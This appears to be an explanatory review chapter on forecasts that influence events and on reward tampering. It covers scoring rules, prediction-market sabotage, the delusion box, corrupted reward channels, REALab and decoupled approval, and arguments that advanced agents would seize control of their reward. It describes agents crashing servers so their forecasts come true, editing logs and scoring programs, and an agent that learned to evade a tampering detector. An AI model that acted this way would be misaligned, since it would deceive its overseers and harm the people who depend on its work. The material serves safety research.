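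But the starting point determines which fixed point the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 0.5 drift down to 0.1, and those starting at 0.7 drift up to 0.9. Nothing prevents a bank run, even though nobody has aimed for one.

The method also fails when there is no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because the patients then get extra care, and any forecast of 70% or lower is too low because they don't. Training on past outcomes pushes the forecasts back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that optimises its Brier score reports exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

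Hudson also lists four ways in which a forecaster could start exploiting its influence even though its developers never trained it to:

- The model may search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or markets may keep the models that score best, which favours models that manipulate.
- A model trained on historical data may carry its habits into a setting where its forecasts have effects, and nobody knows which habits those will be.
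- Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* argues in its discussion that training only on historical cases where the forecast had no effect gives a model no experience of cases where it does, so it is unclear how such training could instil the right behaviour in them. During this training, a model that aims to match its forecasts to the world and one that aims for a high score would receive identical feedback.

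### Asking about a world without the forecast

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed asking the AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. A random device occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, and the AI receives a score only in those cases. The hidden forecast can't affect the event, so the original proof applies again and honesty is optimal.

In the hospital, a patient whose forecast stays hidden gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of death whatever the AI reported. The AI therefore does best by reporting 90%. When the doctors see the forecast, they provide the extra care.

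If the hospital hides one forecast in twenty to use for scoring, one high-risk patient in twenty goes without care that would probably have saved them. Hiding fewer forecasts harms fewer patients but leaves less data for training. Each forecast also gives only the risk if the doctors don't see it, so they don't learn from it that extra care would cut the risk to 20%. This is a bigger problem for the newspaper, because its readers want to know how safe the bank is now that the forecast has been published.

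### Asking about each possible response

A principal can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures for a given emissions scenario. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) show in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* that correct forecasts of this kind are guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast influences the event only through the response. The hospital meets this condition if the forecast affects patients only through the doctors' decision. This is harder for the newspaper, because the response to its forecast consists of thousands of separate withdrawals, which together are almost the same thing as the bank run.

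Even when correct forecasts exist, a proper rule may not reward them. If the AI honestly forecasts a 20% risk of death with care and 90% without, the doctors give care and its expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the doctors withhold care, its 90% forecast is accurate, and its expected loss is 0.09. The AI gains by steering the hospital towards deaths because they are easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, a standard proper rule fails whenever it rewards honest forecasts of some distributions more than others, as the Brier and logarithmic rules both do.

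Randomizing decisions, which fixes decision markets, would also work here, but the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care on purpose. Boeken and colleagues offer two alternatives. In one, the hospital rewards the AI mainly for the result, for example with 1 if the patient survives, and adds a smaller reward for accuracy. Care raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.8, so withholding it lowers the AI's expected survival reward by 0.7. If the accuracy reward can vary by less than 0.7, the AI can't make up for that loss by making the outcome more predictable. This method requires principals to put numbers on what they want, which is easy for survival but hard for most other things they care about.

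The other alternative removes the reward for predictability. The hospital groups patients of the same type, compares the forecast risk q with the share s who died among n patients, and charges the AI

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. An honest forecast therefore has an expected charge of zero whichever treatment the patients get, and the AI has no reason to favor treatments that make deaths easier to predict. The charge works on average even for small groups, but the hospital needs at least two comparable patients for each treatment it uses. For the same reason, the method can't be applied to a single case, such as whether a particular bank fails.

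### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the same incentive without using repeated cases or a measure of what the principal wants. Two or more AIs make forecasts for every action, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of two AIs steers the hospital towards predictable deaths, the expected loss of each AI falls from 0.16 to 0.09, so the difference between them stays at zero.

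The AIs also have a reason to expose each other's lies. Suppose the hospital uses the most favourable forecast that any AI gives for each treatment, then chooses the best treatment. If both AIs claim a 95% risk with extra care, either can switch to the true 20%, and the hospital then provides the care. The honest AI has an expected loss of 0.16 and the other has 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225, so the honest AI gains 0.5625 and its rival loses the same amount. If an AI makes a bad treatment look good, its rival can outscore it by reporting the truth about that treatment, which doesn't change the decision. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the action it likes best and the forecasts for that action are honest, and also shows that only zero-sum scoring achieves this. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, though the AIs gain nothing by making them wrong.

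In toy experiments, AIs trained on the zero-sum score were more accurate and led to better decisions. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more completely than directly removing the incentive to manipulate did.

The main proof assumes that every AI estimates the probabilities correctly. If some estimates are more accurate than others, an AI can again gain by steering the decision. For example, if one AI has the exact risk of an operation and its rival's estimate is off by 0.2, the first expects to win by 0.04 if the hospital operates and to break even otherwise. Competition also removes only the incentive that comes from the score. If two copies of one model share another incentive to bring about a particular decision, they can give the same false forecast and each still score zero, as they would have with honest forecasts.

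### Forecasting first and acting afterwards

A forecaster that can act on the event can change the outcome even if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose the company asks the repair agent in the evening for the probability that the service will stay up overnight, and gives it a reward of 1 − (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the service stays up and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes the probability is 0.6 and reports 0.6, its expected reward is 0.76, but it can get a reward of 1 by reporting 0 and then crashing the server.

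The second forecast is perfectly accurate and the agent believes it, so it would pass any test of honesty even though the agent manipulated the event. The agent could also earn 1 by reporting 1 and keeping the service up, but breaking a server is usually much easier than keeping a faulty one running.

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage.

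A forecaster's control over the event isn't always a problem. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies crowdsourcing workers who forecast their own behaviour, such as when they will photograph a particular place. A worker might announce a time and then stick to it to collect the accuracy payment, but the requester loses nothing if it only wants to know when the photo will arrive. The company with the faulty server, by contrast, cares which outcome it gets.

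### Paying for success as well as accuracy

Shi and colleagues characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward an agent for making things worse for the principal. For a single event that the principal wants to happen, the condition is that G never falls as the event's probability rises. If the agent's actions leave the event with probability q, then by the tangent picture the most the agent can earn is G(q), by reporting q. The agent therefore can't gain by lowering the probability, even if it also makes a false report.

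The payment 1 − (r − x)² fails this test because its curve, G(p) = 1 − p + p², equals 1 at both ends and dips to 0.75 in the middle. The curve G(p) = p² passes because an honest agent's expected pay always rises with the chance of success. The payment with this curve is 2r − r² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't.

These payments are the Brier deduction plus a bonus of 1 for success. When the agent couldn't affect the event, a bonus that depended only on the outcome didn't change its choices. Now that it can, the bonus gives it a reason to make success more likely. The table applies both rules to the overnight repair, assuming that careful work lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and that the agent always forecasts honestly.

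| What the agent does | Chance the service stays up | Expected gain under 1 − (r − x)² | Expected gain with G(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Works carelessly | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Crashes the server | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under the first rule, even an agent that would never crash the server does slightly better by working carelessly. The second rule makes careful work the best of the three options.

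To use such a rule, the principal has to know which outcome it prefers, and with more than two outcomes it has to know how it values them. If it might turn out to want either success or failure, and must avoid rewarding harm in both cases, G has to be flat, and the rule doesn't reward accuracy. If the principal knows that the agent can't push the probability below 0.4, G only has to rise from 0.4 upwards, and a success bonus of 0.2 is enough. Shi and colleagues extend their results to principals who are uncertain about their own preferences and to agents with restricted actions.

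The principal must also be able to recognise success. An agent that turns away nearly all traffic keeps the server up and earns close to 1 under either rule. It gains about 0.26 under the first rule and 0.46 under the second by switching from careful work to this trick. A bonus that protects the company against sabotage therefore gives the agent more reason to exploit a bad definition of success.

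*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) solves a similar problem for completion times. A worker tells a manager how long a task should take, the manager makes the official forecast, and the worker can then slow down. If the company penalises the squared error of the forecast, a worker who could finish in three days but has a forecast of five minimises the penalty by finishing on the fifth day.

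Scoring the two people by different rules doesn't solve this. Suppose the manager loses points equal to the squared error of the forecast, and the worker receives twice the forecast number of days, minus the actual number. The worker gains by finishing early, but also gains from a long forecast. If the task needs only five days, the two can still agree on a forecast of eight and finish in exactly eight. The manager then gets a perfect score and the worker gets 8 points, compared with 5 if they had forecast five days and finished in five.

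Bacon and colleagues find the full set of rules that get honest information, accurate forecasts and best effort without rewarding such deals. Both people's scores must be proper, and the worker's score and the combined score must never rise with the time taken. If no task can take longer than ten days, the company can score each of them at minus the squared error, plus t² − 20t, where t is the actual time in days. With a forecast of five days, each day of delay lowers each score by 10 points, so the worker who can finish in three days does so. The company has to know the ten-day limit to set the penalty high enough. The model also assumes that a worker can hide a finished task but can't pass off an unfinished one as complete, which isn't true of a coding agent that can edit its own test results.

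### Why protection costs more in a market

A market scoring rule pays each trader for the change in score, as in a decision market. Adding a success bonus to the score has no effect, because the bonus cancels out of the difference. Under the Brier rule, a trader who lowers the forecast of a project's success from 0.8 to 0.6 loses 0.12 if the project succeeds and gains 0.28 if it fails. The trader is therefore 0.4 better off if the project fails, however likely it still is to succeed.

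To remove the temptation, the principal has to give this trader, and every other trader who might sabotage the event, a separate success bonus of at least 0.4. An ordinary Brier market that opens at 0.5 costs at most 0.25 in total, however many people trade. Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, with n traders, any mechanism that never rewards harm must cost on the order of n times as much as one that may reward it.

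The comparison makes sense only if both mechanisms give traders an equally strong incentive to be accurate, since a principal could otherwise save money by shrinking every payment. Shi, Conitzer and Guo's erratum (2009) corrects their definition of this incentive. A rule provides incentive c if, for any constant report a lazy trader might give, there is some true probability at which an honest report earns at least c more. For the Brier rule c is 0.25, because always reporting 0.5 earns a trader 0.25 less than an honest report when the event is certain.

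### Traders who influence the outcome

Most companies that run prediction markets don't pay such bonuses, so whether their traders turn to sabotage depends on what else they stand to gain or lose. Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das studied people who trade on an outcome and then vote on it, as students might when they bet on an instructor's rating and later fill in the evaluation. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) summarises their result that people who don't trade vote honestly, but people who do may vote to suit their earlier trades. Chakraborty and Das call this outcome manipulation, and distinguish it from price manipulation, in which a trader distorts the price for an outside reward.

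In their voting game, every vote is equally burdensome to the voter, so even a small market position can change how someone votes. Di and colleagues change that assumption. Two employees, Alice and Bob, work on a project for several weeks and decide each week whether to work hard. The project's chance of success depends on how many weeks they work hard, and both trade in a market on whether it will succeed. Working hard also brings its own penalty or reward outside the market.

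When hard work brings a net reward within the right range, both employees always work hard and trade honestly. When it brings a net loss within that range, they never work hard but still trade honestly. In both cases, the market doesn't change how hard they work. When hard work brings neither a net reward nor a net loss, they may slack off and misreport.

A modest reward for hard work can be enough to offset the incentive to slack. If Alice and Bob contribute equally to a ten-week project, one more hard week from Alice raises the chance of success by 0.05. If she has lowered the forecast from 0.8 to 0.6 and won't trade again, slacking for a week raises her expected market payoff by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so any weekly reward above 0.02 makes hard work the better choice. A trader who could ruin the whole project in one afternoon would need a far larger reward not to do so. The result also relies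 on the quadratic rule and on each employee assuming that the other doesn't plan ahead.

The market operator can limit the size of trades instead, as Huang and Shoham proposed in 2014. That caps what a saboteur can win, but Di and colleagues note that it may also stop honest traders from moving the price far enough to match their beliefs.

### Traders with outside incentives

Some traders can't change the event but gain from a decision that depends on the market price. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) gives the example of a US health agency that uses a market forecast of flu activity to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker that trades in the market profits from a high forecast, whatever it knows about the flu.

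In their model, the vaccine maker trades first, followed by a second trader without outside interests. If everyone knows about the maker's incentive, the final price can still reflect everything both traders know. A maker with evidence of a severe flu season pushes the price above its own belief and accepts a loss in the market. A maker with evidence of a mild season would lose more by pushing the price that high, and the extra vaccine sales wouldn't cover the loss. The second trader can therefore tell which evidence the maker has and correct the price. Similarly, in Michael Spence's model of the job market, able workers get a costly degree to show employers that they are able.

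This requires the outside incentive and the initial beliefs to satisfy a particular condition. Even then, there are other equilibria in which the maker trades the same way whatever it knows, so the price never reflects its information. If the second trader is unsure whether the maker has an outside incentive, and the possible incentive is large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the information. A principal who uses a market to make decisions therefore has a reason to require traders to disclose their outside incentives, even ones the principal can't remove.

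Chen, Gao and colleagues review mixed evidence from real and experimental markets. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a party emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts in a betting market, hoping that a higher price would influence voters. The price moved only temporarily. In a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson and colleagues, half of the traders received extra pay when prices were high. They bid prices up, but the other traders knew that manipulators were present and accepted lower prices. The market stayed as accurate as before. The manipulators in that experiment could affect the asset's price but not its value.

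## Tampering with the observations that determine reward

Every reward rule so far has relied on a record that somebody else keeps. If the repair agent can edit the log, it can forecast a 100% chance that the service will stay up, delete any sign of an outage and get a perfect Brier score. A success bonus increases what it gains by tampering. Researchers have used models of idealised agents to work out which goals give an agent a reason to tamper and which designs remove that reason.

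### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between an agent and the world and replaces each observation o with d(o) before the agent receives it. The agent chooses the function d at every step as part of its action, so it can see whatever it likes. The agents in the model have unlimited computing power, always take the action with the highest expected value, and differ only in what they value.

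Suppose a reward-seeking agent thinks there may be a box that lets it control its observations. Its reward is part of each observation, so it could set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.7 without using the box will use it by the time it is 77% sure that the box exists.

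A goal-seeking agent gets its value once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent prefers to fake it whenever P is above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which values correct forecasts of its next observation, makes the box produce a sequence that the agent can always predict. The repair agent did something similar when it forecast an outage and then crashed the server.

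The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations that rule out possible worlds. An observation the agent wrote itself rules out nothing, so the agent has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows how its world works, and expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present most of these results as arguments, not full proofs.

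The reward-seeking agent needs to fake only the reward, so it can still see everything else. This matters in an extension of the model where the world can rewrite the agent's code. There, an agent with a working box gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. In the special case that Ring and Orseau analyse, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

### True reward and observed reward

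A delusion box gives the agent complete control over its observations, but most real faults are narrower. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward (the paper's term for the intended reward) and an observed reward, and a corruption function converts the true reward into the observed one. In the shower, the function converts every true reward into 1, the maximum. In an uncorrupted state, it changes nothing.

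The model measures performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew everything about the world from the start. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the highest regret any agent could have. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes could be false too. For each world where the cakes are good and the shower is worthless, another world produces the same observations with the true values reversed.

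Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Even if the agent can move freely, high rewards are common and only a few states are corrupt, in some worlds an agent that maximises observed reward loses nearly all the true reward it could have had. The same is true of an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. It can't tell a genuine high reward from a false one, because it learns each state's reward only while it is in that state, so no observation from elsewhere can contradict a false reading.

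Observations made from elsewhere can contradict it. Suppose a robot knows that the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and that its sensor fails in at most one of them. It observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. If it can observe only the room it is in, three possibilities remain:

- Both observations are right.
- The shower is really worth 0.
- The kitchen is really worth 1.

If the agent can also ask about each room while in the other, and gets the same two answers in both rooms, only the first possibility remains, because any other would require the sensor to fail in both rooms.

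More generally, if at most q states corrupt the observations an agent makes from them, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, because the correct observations outnumber the false ones. One observation from a state that the designers have made safe, such as their laboratory, is also enough. The company with the faulty service could likewise compare the server's own log with measurements from customers' computers. These methods work against faults that depend on where the agent is when it makes an observation, but not if every source repeats the same mistake, for instance because one biased supervisor wrote them all.

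An agent that can't cross-check can still avoid seeking the highest reward. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper tests this in a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and several good tiles were worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, collected an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent collected the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. Its results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. The method would help little with the overnight repair if there are more ways to fake a clean log than to fix the service.

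### Drawing the incentive

Causal influence diagrams show where an incentive to tamper comes from. Each node represents something that matters in a decision. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that one node can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The designer completes the model by adding the probability of each outcome given the nodes that point to it, and the agent chooses how to act on what it knows.

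For the overnight repair, the paths from the agent's action to its reward include:

- action → service → log → reward
- action → log → reward
- action → scoring program → reward

The company wants the agent to earn its reward through its effect on the service. An agent that deletes log lines instead influences its reward by changing the log directly. It can also leave the log alone and rewrite the program that computes the reward from it.

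In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so increases its observed reward. In a causal diagram, an agent can have such a goal for a node only if the node lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. If the company removes the agent's write access to both the log and the scoring program, the direct paths disappear, and the agent no longer has a reason to tamper through them.

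The diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The effect could be zero or could lower the reward. For example, an agent has no reason to rewrite a scoring program that already gives the maximum reward in every case.

Sometimes every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions. For example, an agent might use a test result only to choose its next repair. The result then affects its reward only by guiding that choice, so the agent gains nothing by making the test show a pass. Its only reason to influence the test is to make it more informative.

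Everitt and colleagues call changing the scoring program *reward function tampering* and changing the information it receives *input tampering*. Deleting log lines is input tampering, which matches record tampering as defined earlier. If people's feedback trains the reward function, influencing that feedback also counts as reward function tampering. In each case, the designers have to specify which changes they accept. For example, a robot can change what its camera shows by turning its head or by taping a picture of a diamond to the lens, but only the picture stops the camera from showing the room.

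### Protecting the reward function

The company could isolate or encrypt the scoring program, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that this will keep working as agents become more capable. They look for designs that give the agent no reason to break in. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its current reward function.

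Suppose the repair agent considers replacing the scoring program with one that always returns 1. A standard agent predicts a reward of 1 in the morning and makes the change. Schmidhuber's kind of agent predicts an outage and scores it as 0 using the program in use tonight, so it gains nothing from the replacement.

But tomorrow's scoring program will still guide tomorrow's actions, which affect results the agent cares about tonight. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present reward function, even from the company. To prevent this, the designers can have the agent plan as if it would always follow its present reward function, whatever happens to the program. It then has no reason to change the program or to stop others from changing it.

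Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in a small grid world. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
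| Uses its present function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |
| Treats what the user provides as evidence of the intended reward | Goes to the user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds |

The design in the last row assumes that the agent trusts the user's correction. The agent never observes the intended reward, so the designers must specify how the user's words and actions relate to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent also has an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, and could interrogate the user by force to do so.

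Another design uses the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe plan. The agent can't get a more favorable function by manipulating the user, much as a forecaster can't influence an event through a forecast that nobody reads.

These guarantees hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. For example, if people read the reward function to decide whether to trust the agent, the agent may want to change the function to impress them.

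### Rewarding what the agent believes

None of this stops the agent from feeding false data to an intact reward function. One response is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the company can withhold it if the agent's commands include an edit to the log. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the job, there is a reward function that rewards only acting that way. But to write that function, designers would have to know the right action for every situation, and they could then program the agent to take it. In practice they need a function that rewards the many ways of succeeding without rewarding any of the many ways of tampering.

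In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and that its reward depend on the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compares this to an owner whose dogs are out of sight, who believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. Watching a film changes what the owner sees but not what the owner believes about the dogs.

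Suppose the repair agent works carelessly and then points the monitor at a machine that never crashes. The log will look clean, and a reward based on the log will be 1. But the agent knows that it moved the monitor, so under its model the service still has only a 0.5 chance of having stayed up. If its reward equals that probability, moving the monitor leaves its expected reward at 0.5, while careful work still has an expected reward of 0.7.

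The designers have to define the reward before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests defining it using descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, that the agent can later match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent has no usable goal. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

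The agent may also be able to change its model of the world. If it could make the model show a running service whatever happened, it would again collect the full reward without earning it. This is *belief tampering*. Everitt and colleagues treat changes to the model like changes to the reward function. An agent that judges future results with its present model, and ignores the effect of later changes to that model, has no incentive to alter it. Its reward still depends on what it honestly believes will happen tonight.

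The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. A learned model may store "90% likely to be up" as a pair of numbers that would mean 10% after retraining. If the reward function misreads some states of the model, the agent can gain by entering those states without believing anything false. The designers therefore need to determine what the agent believes, and the same problem makes it difficult to train systems to answer honestly.

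The agent's model also may not include the fact the company cares about, which is whether the service went down. An agent that learns to predict its future observations has reason to keep track of an outage only if the outage could affect those observations. If no customer complains and no other log records the crash, a model in which the service went down and one in which it stayed up can make identical predictions. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs therefore still requires evidence of the event.

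### Moving blocks to change the score

Most of these designs existed only as theory until *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated 3D world where agents could physically tamper with their feedback. An ordinary simulator sends the reward through a channel the agent can't reach, but REALab stores it as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The program reports a reward by moving one block, and the agent's learning algorithm then reads the distance, so an agent can change the reading by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one of the blocks corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

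In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, and taking it ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An agent trained on the reward from the blocks went straight to them, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and tried to maximise only the value given in the next piece of advice. It collected apples until it came near a block, then picked the block up.

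That third agent cared only about its next piece of feedback, so it had no reason to travel to the blocks, but it did gain by tampering when one action was enough. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that removes that gain as well. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor rates how good that other action would be, including its later consequences, and training makes the rated action more or less likely according to the rating.

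Suppose an agent can either repair a server or edit its own feedback. The supervisor's honest ratings are 1 for repairing and 0 for editing, and an edit adds 10 to whichever rating arrives next. In ordinary training the agent gets 1 when it repairs and 10 when it edits, so it learns to edit. Now suppose the agent instead asks the supervisor to rate an action chosen separately from the one it takes. If it edits with probability p at each step, the average rating it receives is 1 + 10p for repairing and 10p for editing. Repairing is rated exactly 1 higher however often the agent edits, so the agent learns to repair.

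In one version of the method, the update multiplies the received rating by the direction of change in the agent's settings that would make the queried action more likely. That direction averages to zero over the actions the agent might ask about. If tampering adds an amount to the rating that doesn't depend on the question, that amount therefore cancels out on average, and the agent learns as if nobody had tampered. But with a large p, the added amounts create noise that can slow learning.

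The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. It fails if the agent can raise the rating of one particular action, for example by leaving a note on the server telling reviewers that deleting logs is routine maintenance. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action without seeing its result, because the agent usually takes a different action from the one being rated.

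They tested it on the apple task with two learning algorithms. A network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor and did not penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
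| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a channel the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no reason to tamper but still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, which is roughly the rate to expect from accidents. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from having the agent maximise only the next approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

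The detector caught every episode of tampering by a previously unseen agent. A new agent was then trained with the detector in place, and whenever the detector caught it tampering, it received a penalty and the episode ended. But this agent learned to move between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A developer who watched only the alarms would have concluded that much of the tampering had stopped.

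The experiments used small networks, about 100 million training steps for most agents, and usually two runs of each method. They showed that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to tamper and continue doing it, and that changing the feedback can prevent this in at least one environment. The percentages don't apply to language-model agents, which have already learned what a log file is before their training on rewards begins.

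### Would an advanced agent take over its own reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced agents would tamper even if people had a perfect measure of success. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and an agent receives it as its reward.

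The argument assumes an agent that has to learn what determines its reward and plans its actions to maximise that reward. An idealised reinforcement learner fits this description, but Hibbard's agent doesn't, because its designers specify what it should value in its model of the world.

The agent must also be good at forming hypotheses about what determines its reward. It could hypothesize that the reward depends on the number on the box, or that it depends on the number that reaches the camera. As long as nobody interferes with the camera, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, and more training of the same kind can't show which is right. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never rule out that sending the reward was itself what pleased people.

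The agent could still behave well if it strongly favoured the intended hypothesis from the start, for example because its designer had built in that preference. The argument therefore holds only if the agent treats the camera hypothesis as a serious possibility. It seems plausible that the agent would, since the camera hypothesis is no more complicated than the intended one and is correct about where the reward comes from.

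The agent must also expect to gain from testing the camera hypothesis, which it could do by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.7, the agent expects 1,000 more readings and it gives the hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. If the hypothesis is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.7 in reward from a single test. If the hypothesis is right, it gains 0.3 on each of the 1,000 readings. On average, the agent therefore loses at most 0.63 and gains 30. An agent that cares only about its next reading would expect to gain only 0.03, so it would leave the camera alone. The remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss are this kind of short-sightedness, imitating people, quantilising, avoiding risk and inferring goals from human behaviour, and they have concerns about all of them.

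The agent must then be able to take and keep control of the signal. People would try to remove the card, so the agent would do better if it could stop them. The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe assumes that extra resources always make the reward a little more secure, and that the agent would win a contest over them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Ring and Orseau described an early version of the same idea, an agent that had the maximum reward and whose only goal was to survive.

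Tampering doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, because an agent might be able to cover a camera without being able to defeat everyone who objects. Catastrophe also doesn't require tampering. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking have been harmless, but argue that sufficiently capable agents tend to cause catastrophes when they pursue any fixed objective about outcomes in a complex world.

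### Whether trained agents seek reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. What the agent comes to want depends on those computations, which need not involve the idea of reward.

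The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when a high reward follows it. An agent that never covers the camera in training never receives the extra reward for doing so, so training doesn't reinforce covering cameras. If it has learned ways of improving the world that raised the number on the box, it may keep using them even after it understands how the camera works. Cohen and colleagues' agent, by contrast, would cover the camera without ever having tried it, because it calculates that doing so would increase its reward.

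The choice of training method therefore matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response to Turner, cites the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Some algorithms learn to predict how much reward possible plans will bring and search for the best one. If such an agent predicts well enough, it can discover tampering as a strategy through planning, as Cohen and colleagues describe.

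Turner's argument is also no reason for developers to leave the record open to tampering during training. If an agent stumbles on a way to raise its score by editing it, the high reward will make it more likely to do so again, whether or not it has any concept of reward. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, later applied a similar distinction to language models that write a test's expected answers directly into their code. A model can learn this unintended solution without seeking reward for its own sake.

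For the same reason, observing that an agent tampers doesn't settle the dispute. The REALab agent that carried blocks and ignored apples behaved as Cohen and colleagues would expect. But it had moved the blocks throughout training and received high rewards for it, so it may simply have learned to carry blocks.

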